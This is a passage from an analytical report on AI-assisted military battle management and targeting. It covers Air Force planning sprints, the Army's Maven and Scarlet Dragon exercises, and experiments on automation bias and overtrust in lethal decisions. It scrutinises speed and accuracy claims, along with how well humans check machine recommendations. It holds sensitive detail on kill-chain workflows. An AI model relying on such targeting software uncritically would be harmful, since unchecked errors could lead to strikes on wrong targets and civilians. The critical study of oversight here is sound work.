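The two stated speeds differ. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves almost two minutes, while producing a plan in under a minute would be a cut of about 95%. The statements may refer to different tasks or to different points at which timing stopped.

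The 97% figure is for one selected program, while the 48% figure is for the typical operator. The Air Force has not published the scores of the other six programs, which might all have scored above 90% or might include some that did worse than the humans. A fair comparison would match the average program with the average crew, or the best program with the best crew.

Picking the best of seven also favors lucky programs. If seven equally good programs each produced valid plans 85% of the time, and evaluators judged 20 plans from each, there would be about a three in four chance that at least one program would score 95% or higher. If the Air Force bought that program, 85% of its plans would be valid in later use. Luck of this size could not explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%, but it is a reason to test the winning program again on new problems before relying on its score.

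Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews worked with unclassified approximations of the systems and data they normally use. The 48% score may therefore be a poor measure of how well an experienced crew does its usual job.

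Everyone received the same briefing, about 20 pages covering the commander's intent and the properties of missiles and jammers. People under pressure forgot parts of it, which gave the computer an advantage that would probably carry over to a war with unfamiliar weapons. But before the test began, people at the company with the best program had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. The program's 97% result depended on that work. If the commander's intent changed overnight, someone would have to redo some of it, and the published times do not include this preparation.

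Breaking Defense reasonably points out that the programs had not spent years in operations centres either, so the problem was new to both sides. That makes the contest somewhat fairer, but the human score is still not a good estimate of normal performance, which the Air Force would need to predict how much the software would improve a trained crew.

### The missing score for the team

Although the series is named for human-machine teaming, neither the software's 97% nor the 48% for people working without it measures how good the plans were after operators had reviewed the software's proposals. That score could be above 97% if operators caught the software's remaining mistakes, or below it if they replaced good plans with their own.

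Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began the sprint as a sceptic, said some of the software's outputs were "about 80% solutions", which made a good foundation. She apparently meant that a plan needed more work, not that one in five was invalid. Evaluators might count a plan as viable even if an operator still wanted to change its timing or add an escort. The minute the software takes to produce a plan would not include the time needed for these changes.

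Elizabeth Frost, the laboratory's lead for the sprints, told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently". She may be right, but her prediction cannot be tested from the published results because, as with Experiment 3, they include no score for the plans crews chose after seeing the software's plans.

Ohlund expects the human role to change as the software improves. He told SIGNAL Media that a human in the loop helps to create the decision, whereas with a human on the loop the computer makes and prioritises all the recommendations and the person "will then just make some final decisions". What he calls "on the loop" still needs a person to decide, so under the usual definitions it would count as in the loop. Two officials could therefore use "on the loop" for systems that behave very differently when the operator does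 nothing.

### Weather and hallucinations in DASH 3

The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff used white-carding, which means they announced events to the crew themselves, for example that a storm had closed an airfield or delayed a flight. This tests whether a crew and its software can change a plan after someone has worked out the weather's effects, but not whether the software would miss that cloud will blind an infrared weapon, the sort of mistake Claude had described after the previous sprint. Finney told SIGNAL Media that weather was a key focus of DASH 3, whereas Ohlund said it was not a primary one.

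Ohlund also said his team had not observed any hallucinations. DVIDS defines these as incorrect or irrelevant outputs, which would include the best program's invalid plans, so he presumably meant something narrower, such as a plan that uses a nonexistent aircraft. The companies had designed their software to reduce this risk, and the organisers watched for it. Giving the software a fixed list of weapons and their properties probably helped too.

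Ohlund did not say how many outputs the organisers checked. If they examined 300 plans and found no hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. If they examined 30, it could be almost 10%. He warned that language models unfamiliar with military jargon and acronyms could still hallucinate. He also told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

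### Sample sizes and scoring rules

The public results of the sprints come from press releases, interviews and remarks at a conference. Readers cannot tell from these how many crews took part, how many plans the evaluators judged or what made a plan valid. None of the sources mentions a technical report with these details, though one may exist inside the government, since the laboratory planned to share the results of DASH 1 with officials.

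The uncertainty in the 48% figure depends on the number of plans. If the crews produced 12 valid plans out of 25, their underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 67%. If they produced 120 out of 250, the range narrows to about 42% to 54%. Both ranges hold only if the plans are independent of one another. If one inexperienced crew wrote half of them, the result would reflect that crew more than battle managers in general.

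The results also depend on the scoring rules. An evaluator might reject any plan that leaves an aircraft short of fuel, or accept it because a tanker could easily join. It would also help to know whether the evaluators could tell which plans came from software, since someone impressed by the technology might be more forgiving and a sceptic might look harder for faults. Removing the names and putting all the plans in the same format would solve most of this problem.

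### MASH, May 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three functions in its Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Six companies and the squadron's programmers took part, and Space Force personnel worked alongside the Air Force's battle managers. Each simulation used three programs from different teams, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote an "orchestrator", software that passes data from one program to the next.

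Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, describes a chain of programs. The first recommends what forces could do about a target. The next ranks the capabilities best suited to each recommended effect, and the last adds whatever supports each pairing of effect and capability.

Suppose the first program mistakes a fuel tanker for the missile truck and recommends destroying it. The next program selects a missile that would destroy a tanker, and the last adds a safe route and a jamming aircraft. These two programs have done their jobs correctly, but the operator receives a detailed plan for attacking the wrong vehicle. The added detail may make the plan look better researched, although none of it concerns the vehicle's identity.

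Errors could add up across the three programs. If each program is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, all three will be right in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At 97% each, the figure is about 91%. These rates are illustrative, because the Air Force has not released any error rates for MASH.

The real figure could be better or worse. A later program might reveal an earlier mistake, for instance by finding no weapon that could produce the proposed effect in time. Programs that all lack weather data would tend to fail on the same cloudy day, so fewer plans would fail than the multiplication suggests. But the three programs' outputs would agree, so the operator would lose the warning that a disagreement provides. Combining the programs could also create new errors. If one program counts disabling a vehicle as "destroy" and the next does not, each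 could work properly alone and still produce a bad plan with the other.

People could check the result of each function before passing it on, but that would take more time, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether operators did so. An operator who sees only the finished plan has to work backwards to find out why the truck was on the list. Before MASH, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for restricting AI to narrow uses at first, because people then still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like. Each function may be narrow enough for that, but the whole chain is much harder to check by intuition.

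The operators in MASH also evaluated the software, reporting faults in its logic to developers sitting behind them. This should find many faults, but in war the developers would be absent and the operators would have other things to do. The companies' programs all used the same interface, which Frost said kept the experience consistent. It might also make it harder for operators to learn the weaknesses of one company's program, such as poor performance in bad weather, unless the screen shows whose program is running.

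Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could now complete five or six in that time. That is about 8 to 12 minutes per tasking. This is one team's impression, and the team had had a week's practice, but it is more informative about teaming than the eight seconds from DASH 2 because it includes the people's work. The five- or sixfold gain is also close to the sevenfold gain in DASH 1. Only tests that timed the software by itself have shown much larger gains.

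Frost reported that operators submitted more and better courses of action in the second week. By then the developers had improved the software and the operators were more used to it, so both could have contributed. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way, but that early trends showed much faster decisions.

He also explained that a battle manager has no authority to order a cyber or space operation. The battle manager prepares the options, and the general who has that authority chooses. A mistake at the start of the chain could therefore pass through three programs and a crew before it reaches the general, who is responsible for the order. The general would see a short list of plans and would have to trust that someone earlier in the chain had looked at the truck.

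### The sprint of July 2026

The next sprint ran from 13 to 23 July 2026, according to G2Xchange's summary of the solicitation. It dealt with "posture and sustain assets", which, as the name suggests, means placing forces and keeping them supplied. The software had to identify gaps, compare trade-offs and assess how an enemy might respond. For example, moving tankers closer to the fight lets fighters stay longer but brings the tankers within range of enemy missiles.

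A Space Force officer led the crew. Ohlund said in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the series was moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what commanders face but harder to score. Evaluators can agree that an aircraft lacks the fuel to reach its target, but they may disagree about whether to risk two tankers for another hour of air cover. On questions like the second, a validity of 97% could mean only that the software's choices match the evaluators' tolerance for risk.

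The laboratory's software also showed companies and operators in real time how each run was going. Quick feedback helps developers find faults. But if the display mostly shows speed, developers will be tempted to save seconds, even by removing a pause in which someone might have noticed an error.

The July sprint also measured workload, as DASH 2 had. An official photograph from 22 July, published with *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026), shows researchers analysing the operators' data. Frost said the event showed that a well-designed team of people and software can "free up an operator's cognitive resources", but the Air Force has not released workload figures from either sprint.

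A lower workload would be an improvement only if operators used the spare attention well. An operator may feel less busy because the software has done the arithmetic and left him time to examine the target, or because he has stopped checking. The researchers could distinguish the two by planting errors and comparing how many the operators caught at each level of workload.

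## Army field exercises with AI-assisted targeting

The Air Force ran its trials mostly on simulated aircraft and targets. The U.S. Army has tested some of the same software outdoors, with real launchers and sometimes live rounds. Field exercises expose problems that a simulation can leave out, but they have produced even fewer measurements than the Air Force trials. One widely repeated figure from these exercises, that 20 people can do the work of 2,000, has no published measurement behind it. Another, that a small team can hit 1,000 targets an hour, was originally a goal.

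### From Project Maven to the Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then U.S. Deputy Secretary of Defense, approved a team to apply AI to drone video. Drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, describes the demonstration that impressed Work. For $120,000, a start-up had trained a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

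Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Project Maven until late 2021, had its algorithms working in Somalia by the end of 2017. The special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. The troops later found some uses for them, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But more than half of Maven's detections at that time were wrong. An analyst using such software has to check every label, which takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save. An analyst who ignores the labels may miss people the software has correctly detected.

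Google supplied some of the early algorithms but did not renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Soldiers at first saw Maven's detections in the programs they already used for drone video. Cukor wanted a single display for the video, the map and the detections, and Palantir's prototype of that display became the Maven Smart System.

People often use "Maven" for both the wider programme and this platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the programme as including the algorithms that recognise objects, and the platform as displaying their results along with other data. The difference matters when something goes wrong in a trial, because the fault could lie in the recognition algorithm, the data or the display, and each needs a different repair.

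The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a program of record, which gives it a regular place in the budget. By then every U.S. regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

### From a yellow box to a fire mission

The Pentagon's public demonstrations show roughly what an operator does. If a drone films a truck carrying an anti-ship missile, for example, a computer-vision model might label the truck as a possible target, and a yellow box would appear around it on the operator's screen. An analyst can confirm or reject the label and check what radar or intercepted signals show at the same place without opening another program.

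If the truck still looks like a target, the operator selects it. The software lists the weapons and aircraft nearby and can rank them by how soon each could strike, how far away it is and how much fuel it has. The request for approval then moves up the chain of command in the same system. Once a commander approves, the operator sends the order. For artillery, this order is a fire mission, which tells a unit what to fire at and where. Sensors capture the result, and analysts record the damage.

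Before Maven, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Cukor has said that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. His figure sounds more like an impression than a time study, but it illustrates how software could save a lot of time without cutting the time spent on analysis. If a job took 100 minutes and software cut the 97 minutes of collecting to two, the job would take five minutes and the analyst would still have three for analysis.

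CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, which would be true in this example. But a team could also finish in five minutes by spending four collecting the data and only one thinking. CSIS offers no comparison of errors that would distinguish the two cases.

Operators can also use a large language model to ask questions about the data in plain English. Its answers may be harder to check than a yellow box, which shows the analyst which part of the picture to examine. A written summary of 40 reports can leave out the one report that contradicts it, and the analyst would have to go back to the reports to discover the omission.

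### Scarlet Dragon

The Army used Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the XVIII Airborne Corps, to develop the platform for targeting. The Corps commands four divisions and deploys at short notice. General Kurilla, its commander at the time, wanted it to become the Army's first "AI-enabled corps".

In the first live test, in late 2020, an algorithm searched commercial satellite images of the Corps' base in North Carolina and found an inflatable tank in the open. The system passed the target to a Marine missile launcher, which hit it. The Army Times article *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that this "digital target pass" took 743 minutes, or more than 12 hours. By August 2024, it took less than one minute, according to Brigadier General John Cogbill, the Corps' deputy commander.

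The inflatable tank stood in for a real one, so the algorithm was right to report it. In a war, an inflatable tank would be a decoy, and a missile fired at it would be wasted. The test does not show whether the algorithm can tell a decoy from a real tank. If it cannot, sending targets to the launcher 700 times faster would not prevent that waste.

It is also unclear when the 743-minute measurement began. Cogbill, quoted by MeriTalk (2024), described the original exercise as taking in data, running AI on it to find possible targets and passing them digitally to a shooter. The 743 minutes could cover all of these steps or only the last one. Colonel Melissa Solsbury, then the Corps' chief data officer, said in October 2021 that the Corps had cut the time for moving data from sensor to shooter by nearly 50% since the first event. She and Cogbill may not have been timing the same process. If they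 were, it still took about six hours after four exercises, and almost all of the improvement came later.

The fourth exercise, in October 2021, was much larger. According to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021), the Corps wanted to know whether applying AI to several data streams could speed up finding and hitting targets. The software searched 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia, and F-35s were due to drop two live bombs on range targets it had picked. C4ISRNET's *Army's Scarlet Dragon uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* (2021) reports that the aircraft did not drop the bombs because bad weather made it unsafe. Officials did not disclose how long the rest of the chain took.

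Solsbury said the weather that stopped the strike also gave the Corps a chance to try radar imagery in poor conditions. The crews in North Carolina had to deal with the weather whether or not the organisers had planned for it, whereas at the DASH sprints in Las Vegas somebody had to supply the software with weather data or announce a storm by hand.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) gives the fullest account of the series. Probasco works at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the paper covers how the Army and its contractors built the system rather than how well it works. Each exercise started with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Staff rehearsed the whole targeting process, including narrowing possible targets to lawful ones. Developers had 90 days between exercises to change the software, and company engineers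 sat beside the soldiers, teaching them and noting their complaints.

Many soldiers were sceptical of the software at first but grew to trust it, though not unconditionally. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. These responses are the best evidence from Scarlet Dragon that people can correct the software.

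A general decline in label accuracy is easier to notice than a single wrong label among 50 correct ones, because many labels start to look wrong at once. The single error is more dangerous if it leads to a strike. Probasco's interviews do not establish how long the soldiers took to notice the decline.

Kurilla judged the project by the efficiency of targeting rather than by whether developers met their milestones. This let the developers change course quickly, and Probasco credits it with much of the project's success. But if efficiency means more targets with fewer people, having a second analyst re-examine each image lowers the score. The project also needed to measure errors, and it may have done so, since it hired the company MORSE to test the software continuously. MORSE's results would be more useful than any of the published speeds.

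### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco writes that the Corps, using Maven, had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell that handled dynamic targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She adds that the Corps used roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

She does not define performance, which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets destroyed, and she gives no figures for either cell. Her stated comparison does not include accuracy. The claim has no endnote, so it is unclear who judged that the two had matched. Her team interviewed people from the Corps and its contractors, watched a training event in June 2023 and received data from the Corps, which was a formal partner in the project. The judgement therefore probably came from the Corps or from researchers using its data.

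Records from 2003 also cast doubt on the number of staff. Orban's wartime Air Force article, *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, describes the cell as a "25-person team". The whole air operations centre around it had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003). Probasco's figure of "more than" 2,000 probably comes from this total, although the total is slightly below 2,000.

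| | Iraq, 2003 | Scarlet Dragon |
|---|---|---|
| People in the targeting cell | 25 | About 20 |
| People in the wider headquarters | 1,966 | Not given |

If the two cells are comparable, the reduction in staff is about a fifth rather than 99%. That probably understates the software's effect, because the 25 may have been only one shift, and they relied on the rest of the centre for intelligence and for checks before each attack. But most of the 1,966 were doing other work for an air campaign of more than 41,000 flights, such as scheduling tankers, rescuing downed crews and keeping missiles clear of aircraft. The Corps' 20 people also had help, including satellite operators and engineers from at least 21 companies. A fair comparison would treat supporting staff the same way on both sides.

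The workload in 2003 was also smaller than the cell's reputation suggests. In 720 hours it handled 156 missions against time-sensitive targets (leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction). Aircraft flew another 686 against other dynamic targets, bringing the total to just over one mission an hour. The hard part was knowing what was at the location. Of the 156 time-sensitive missions, 102 were against targets classed as weapons of mass destruction. Some of these targets may have been missiles or launchers, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. A cell can be very efficient at striking the places that intelligence staff name even when many of them are the wrong places.

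Stutz (2003) explains in *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* that the 2003 team also had to estimate collateral damage before any strike and then look for a weapon that would reduce it. Staff at Scarlet Dragon could rehearse this step, but nobody lived beside the practice targets, so a poor estimate would not have harmed any civilians.

The claim has grown as others have repeated it. Army Times wrote that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload". CSIS called the comparison the most striking public measure of the system's productivity. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco as saying that Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Her paper does not report a hundredfold saving in time or make any claim about accuracy. The factor of 100 may instead come from the ratio of staff, 2,000 to 20.

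The software may well have let the Corps do this work with far fewer people. Putting the images, the weapons and the approval in one system would save a lot of labour, even if the reduction was smaller than the claimed factor of 100. But the comparison does not justify cutting a real targeting staff to 20, because some of the people removed might be the ones who catch the mistakes.

### A thousand targets an hour

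*Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters* (St Clair, 2025), the Army's account of the exercise in December 2025, gives no hourly rate. It describes soldiers loading a truck-mounted rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while the launcher received targets through Maven. Radar crews tracked Apache helicopters and drones and sent the data to the Corps' headquarters. One participant liked that the event was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That freedom is good for trying out ideas but would make it hard to measure a reliable hourly rate.

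The figure of 1,000 comes from Probasco's August 2024 paper. She wrote that Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 good decisions in an hour, and she counted decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. A team that considered 1,000 possible targets in an hour and rejected 990 of them would meet this goal with ten strikes.

Within weeks, Army Times was describing the goal differently, with a headline that small teams might "probe" 1,000 targets an hour. Defense News ran the same article as *This system could allow small Army teams to hit 1,000 targets* (2024), with a summary that described identifying and striking 1,000 targets an hour as one goal for a team of 20 or fewer. Both headlines were hedged, but neither they nor the summary mentioned rejecting targets, the part of the goal that depends most on human judgement.

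To meet the goal of 1,000 decisions in an hour, twenty people working without a pause would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision. If one officer had to approve them all, he would have 3.6 seconds for each. If the team dismissed 900 first, he would have 36 seconds for each of the remaining 100. That might be enough to confirm a tank in an empty desert, but not to work out who is inside a building. Probasco's wording could also mean that several units share the 1,000, which would give each unit more time for each decision.

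The Corps' real work has been much slower than this. From May 2022 it used Maven to pass possible targets, which it called "points of interest", to Ukraine. According to Kraus, it passed 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, which is about 11 an hour. The Ukrainians still had to decide whether to fire. Manson's more recent figures for the whole system, reported by GZERO Media (2026), are about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 a day, or about 208 an hour, afterwards. The higher figure is how many targets the system can process and doesn't show how many anyone examined or struck, though the United States has since used Maven in its war against Iran.

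### African Lion, 2026

African Lion is a yearly exercise that the United States leads in Africa. In 2026 it ran from 20 April to 8 May with more than 5,600 people from over 40 nations. In one drill in Morocco, staff in an operations centre in Agadir used Palantir's software to direct an artillery strike on a range hundreds of miles away. "Five years ago, this might have taken two or three hours," Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News (2026). "We did it in three minutes." A person approved the target and ordered the strike.

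The anecdote is good evidence that a headquarters can complete this process in about three minutes with a person still approving the strike, at least once and in a drill. It can't support the 40- to 60-fold gain implied by the two times, because the two or three hours are only an officer's estimate of how long the process might have taken in 2021, when the staff, radios and procedures would have been different too.

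The size of the gain also depends on which earlier case is used for comparison. According to Orban, the time-sensitive targeting cell in 2003 sometimes got help to special operations troops within two to three minutes without any of this software. The first Scarlet Dragon pass, in late 2020, took more than 12 hours. The drill in Morocco was no faster than the 2003 cell but almost 250 times faster than the first Scarlet Dragon pass. Neither case is a fair baseline because the tasks differed. In 2003, for example, an armed aircraft may already have been overhead.

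Leonguerrero managed the project that was to bring more than 40 companies to the exercise to test their products (U.S. Army, 2026), so he knew the technology well and had reason to want it to succeed. The official closing account, *Historic African Lion 26 concludes* (Birk, 2026), quotes a sergeant major who said that the tests had shortened the kill chain, but it reports no times or error rates.

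The Army did plan to collect data from the soldiers through digital surveys on how the equipment performed, and to turn the results into a scorecard for each company. Surveys can show that a screen is unreadable in sunlight or that a battery fails in the heat, but they are a poor way to find out how often the software picked the wrong target, because a soldier who accepted a wrong target without noticing would give the software a good score.

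### ASGARD in Estonia

The British Army hopes that connecting its forces will make them faster and more lethal. Its ASGARD project links sensors, headquarters and weapons through a digital network, which the Army tested in Estonia in 2025. General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, said in July 2024 that he wanted to double the Army's fighting power in three years and triple it by the end of the decade.

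Walker's multiples were ambitions for the whole Army, set before the Estonia trial, so they are not results from it. Testing them would require a definition of fighting power. If a brigade destroyed 10 vehicles a day before it had the network and 20 a day with it, its lethality would have doubled by a simple count. But if five of the 20 were decoys or civilian vehicles, while all of the original 10 were real targets, the gain would be half as large.

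A force can also become more lethal without its staff making better decisions, for example by getting longer-range missiles. To understand the human role in Estonia, it would be more useful to know who approved each simulated strike, what that person could see, and how many bad proposals they rejected.

### What the approving person could see

The American accounts describe the tools in some detail but say little about the moment of approval.

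| Setting | Information available to staff | Published time | Time spent on approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 (Orban) | Satellite photos, maps, lists of aircraft and weapons | Two to three minutes in the fastest cases | Not given |
| Scarlet Dragon (Probasco, Army Times) | Highlighted images, a map of targets and friendly forces | Under one minute for the target pass | Not given |
| African Lion (CBS News) | Palantir's platform and a large shared screen | Three minutes for the decision | Not given |

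The second column lists the information available to staff as a whole, which may be more than the approving officer looked at. Maven can show users different data depending on their role and security clearance. This helps when allies take part, because the system can withhold secrets from them. But it also means an officer who approves a strike may not see the same data as the analyst who identified the target. None of the accounts describes the approving officer's own screen.

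The times also don't show how long the officer had to decide. At African Lion the approval must have taken less than three minutes, because the staff also had to find out about the target and choose a weapon in that time. If that work took two and a half minutes, the officer had 30 seconds, but if the software did it in ten seconds, he could have had almost three minutes, which is plenty for a target on an empty range.

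Manson's reporting suggests that some operators use very little of the time they have. One officer told her that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This was reasonable if the labels were almost always right and he could see that at a glance, but if he had stopped looking, he would have accepted a wrong label just as quickly. Manson thinks the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding as the process gets faster, according to GZERO Media.

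The Army could probably use records it already has to find out how officers review strike requests. The request, the images and the approval all pass through one system, which could log when an officer opened an image and when he approved the strike. The Army would learn much more about the human role from the median time between the two, and the share of requests that officers refused, than from the three-minute figure from Morocco.

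## Controlled studies of whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A few teams have tested whether people catch a machine's mistakes by deliberately giving them wrong advice on simple military tasks. A log of approval times could not show this, because it would record only how long an officer looked at a target. The experiments mostly used students and members of the public, and their results differ widely. In one, cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice about 8% of the time. In another, people reversed well over half of their choices when a robot giving random advice disagreed with them. The results differ partly because some participants could check more for themselves than others, and partly because the researchers counted differently.

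### One trial at West Point

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries. To make the groups similar, they limited the public group to people 25 or younger who had attended university.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy. They learned to tell the two apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each aircraft.

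Suppose a cadet in an easier round sees a partly obscured aircraft whose tail and wing tips match the enemy type, and answers "enemy". A message then says that an AI algorithm has identified the aircraft as friendly, and that the algorithm has been extensively tested and trained for these conditions. The screen reminds him of his first answer and asks for a final one. He catches the algorithm's mistake if he keeps "enemy", but changing to "friendly" is an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice.

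The message varied at random. The adviser could be an algorithm or a human analyst, thoroughly tested or still in testing, and right or wrong. These eight combinations were about equally common, so about half the advice was wrong. In a ninth condition, the cadet read that his team could not reach him, and his first answer stood. The harder rounds hid one feature completely, so nobody could verify the answer. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in the easier rounds.

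### What the percentages count

| Easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all the trials in the top row, including the half in which the advice was correct and could not have misled anyone. Kahn and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as age and sex, on the wrong-advice trials alone. It gives rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates are roughly double because they cover only about half the trials, with 20 mistakes in about 258 trials for the cadets and 143 in about 796 for the public. They are a better guide to how often wrong advice misleads people. The cadets' rate is based on only 20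 mistakes, and its plausible range is 4.4% to 12.1%.

The 45% in the bottom row is harder to interpret because it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the algorithm's advice, and who therefore had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues call the figure algorithm aversion and describe their analysis as covering trials in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer, but the table has too many trials for that. If 702 people each do five easier rounds and receive an algorithm's advice in four out of nine, that makes 1,560 trials, close to the 1,592 in the table. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524, against 516 in the table. Random advice on a question with two answers contradicts the first answer half the time, so the contradicted trials alone would number about 780 and 260.

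This could account for most of the supposed aversion. If half the advice was correct, the public kept its first answer in 718 of about 796 correct-advice trials, or nine in ten. In 100 such trials, 10 people might switch from a wrong answer to the right one while 90 keep their first answer. If 80 first answers were already right, 10 of the 20 people who were wrong rejected a correction, a true refusal rate of 50%. If 60 were already right, 30 of the 40 who were wrong rejected one, a rate of 75%. The published figures are consistent with both.

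So the study does not establish that aversion was more common than automation bias, or that the cadets were as averse as the public, although it reports both findings. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the algorithm.

The same way of counting makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because it includes people whose first answer already matched the wrong advice and who therefore could not switch to follow it. If 70% of the public's first answers were right, wrong advice would have overturned about 26% of those right answers, rather than 18%.

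It is also hard to call any of these refusals a mistake, because algorithm aversion presupposes a reliable machine and this one was right only half the time. A cadet who usually recognised the aircraft would have scored best by ignoring the machine. The cadets did not know it was so unreliable, so their refusals may still reflect their attitudes, but on average they were not bad decisions.

### Why the cadets made fewer mistakes

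Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a 0-to-1 index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience, against 0.25 for the public. They were also warier of AI, with more disagreeing than agreeing that it is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public clearly leaned towards agreeing. But in the regression, being a West Point cadet predicted who would follow wrong advice, while AI background and attitudes to AI did not.

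A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, or tried harder. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to that of an algorithm described as thoroughly tested. The regression adjusts for practice scores and still finds a gap, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removes only part of the cadets' advantage.

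The groups differed in other ways too. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, by which time AI tools were far more common. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a tiny amount of course credit. A cleaner test of training would take a single year's cadets, teach a random half how such software fails, then give them all the same task.

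It is also unclear how well the results apply to people who work on targets. An experienced analyst might spot errors that a cadet would miss, or might have stopped looking closely after approving so many correct labels. A 12-minute survey also doesn't reproduce the fatigue of a night shift or the pressure of a commander waiting for an answer.

The experiment tested only one kind of overreliance. People could change an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the results do not show how often they overlook something when the software makes no recommendation. An analyst who looks only inside the yellow boxes on Maven's display could miss a launcher that the software has not marked.

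### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults. Earlier research, such as Mary Cummings's work on missile-control interfaces in the early 2000s, had often studied pilots, narrow samples or older kinds of automation.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to be the most easily swayed, because they would overestimate it. They thought people who knew nothing about AI would distrust it and people who knew a lot would have learned its limits. The results roughly matched these expectations. After advice from an algorithm, people with the least AI background had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more background and 16% for those with the most.

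These percentages include switches to correct advice, so they measure influence rather than error. The people with the most background may have rejected good advice as well as bad. There were also very few of them, since only 25 of 9,016 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The 16% therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to everyone else.

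The West Point regression found no effect of AI background, which seems to conflict with this result, but they could both be right. The regression used only 870 trials and modeled any effect as a steady rise or fall, so a rise followed by a fall could have cancelled out.

In the larger survey, people also relied more on advice when they were less able to judge for themselves. They switched after an algorithm's advice 3.5 percentage points more often when the pictures were harder, and about one point less often for each additional correct answer they had given in the practice rounds.

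### Simulated drone strikes

An experiment with a much harder task produced much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, which made them take the task seriously. Participants then saw eight aerial images in a row, each shown for 0.65 seconds with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then gave a final answer and decided whether to fire a missile.

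The robot told participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 people in the second, which ran online, did so 67% of the time. The two groups reversed their decisions about whether to fire 62% and 67% of the time.

The reversals reduced accuracy. In the first experiment, 72% of the initial identifications were right, but in the trials where the robot disagreed, only 54% of the final ones were. In the second, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement gave no information about the target. Since most first answers were right, changing one was more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

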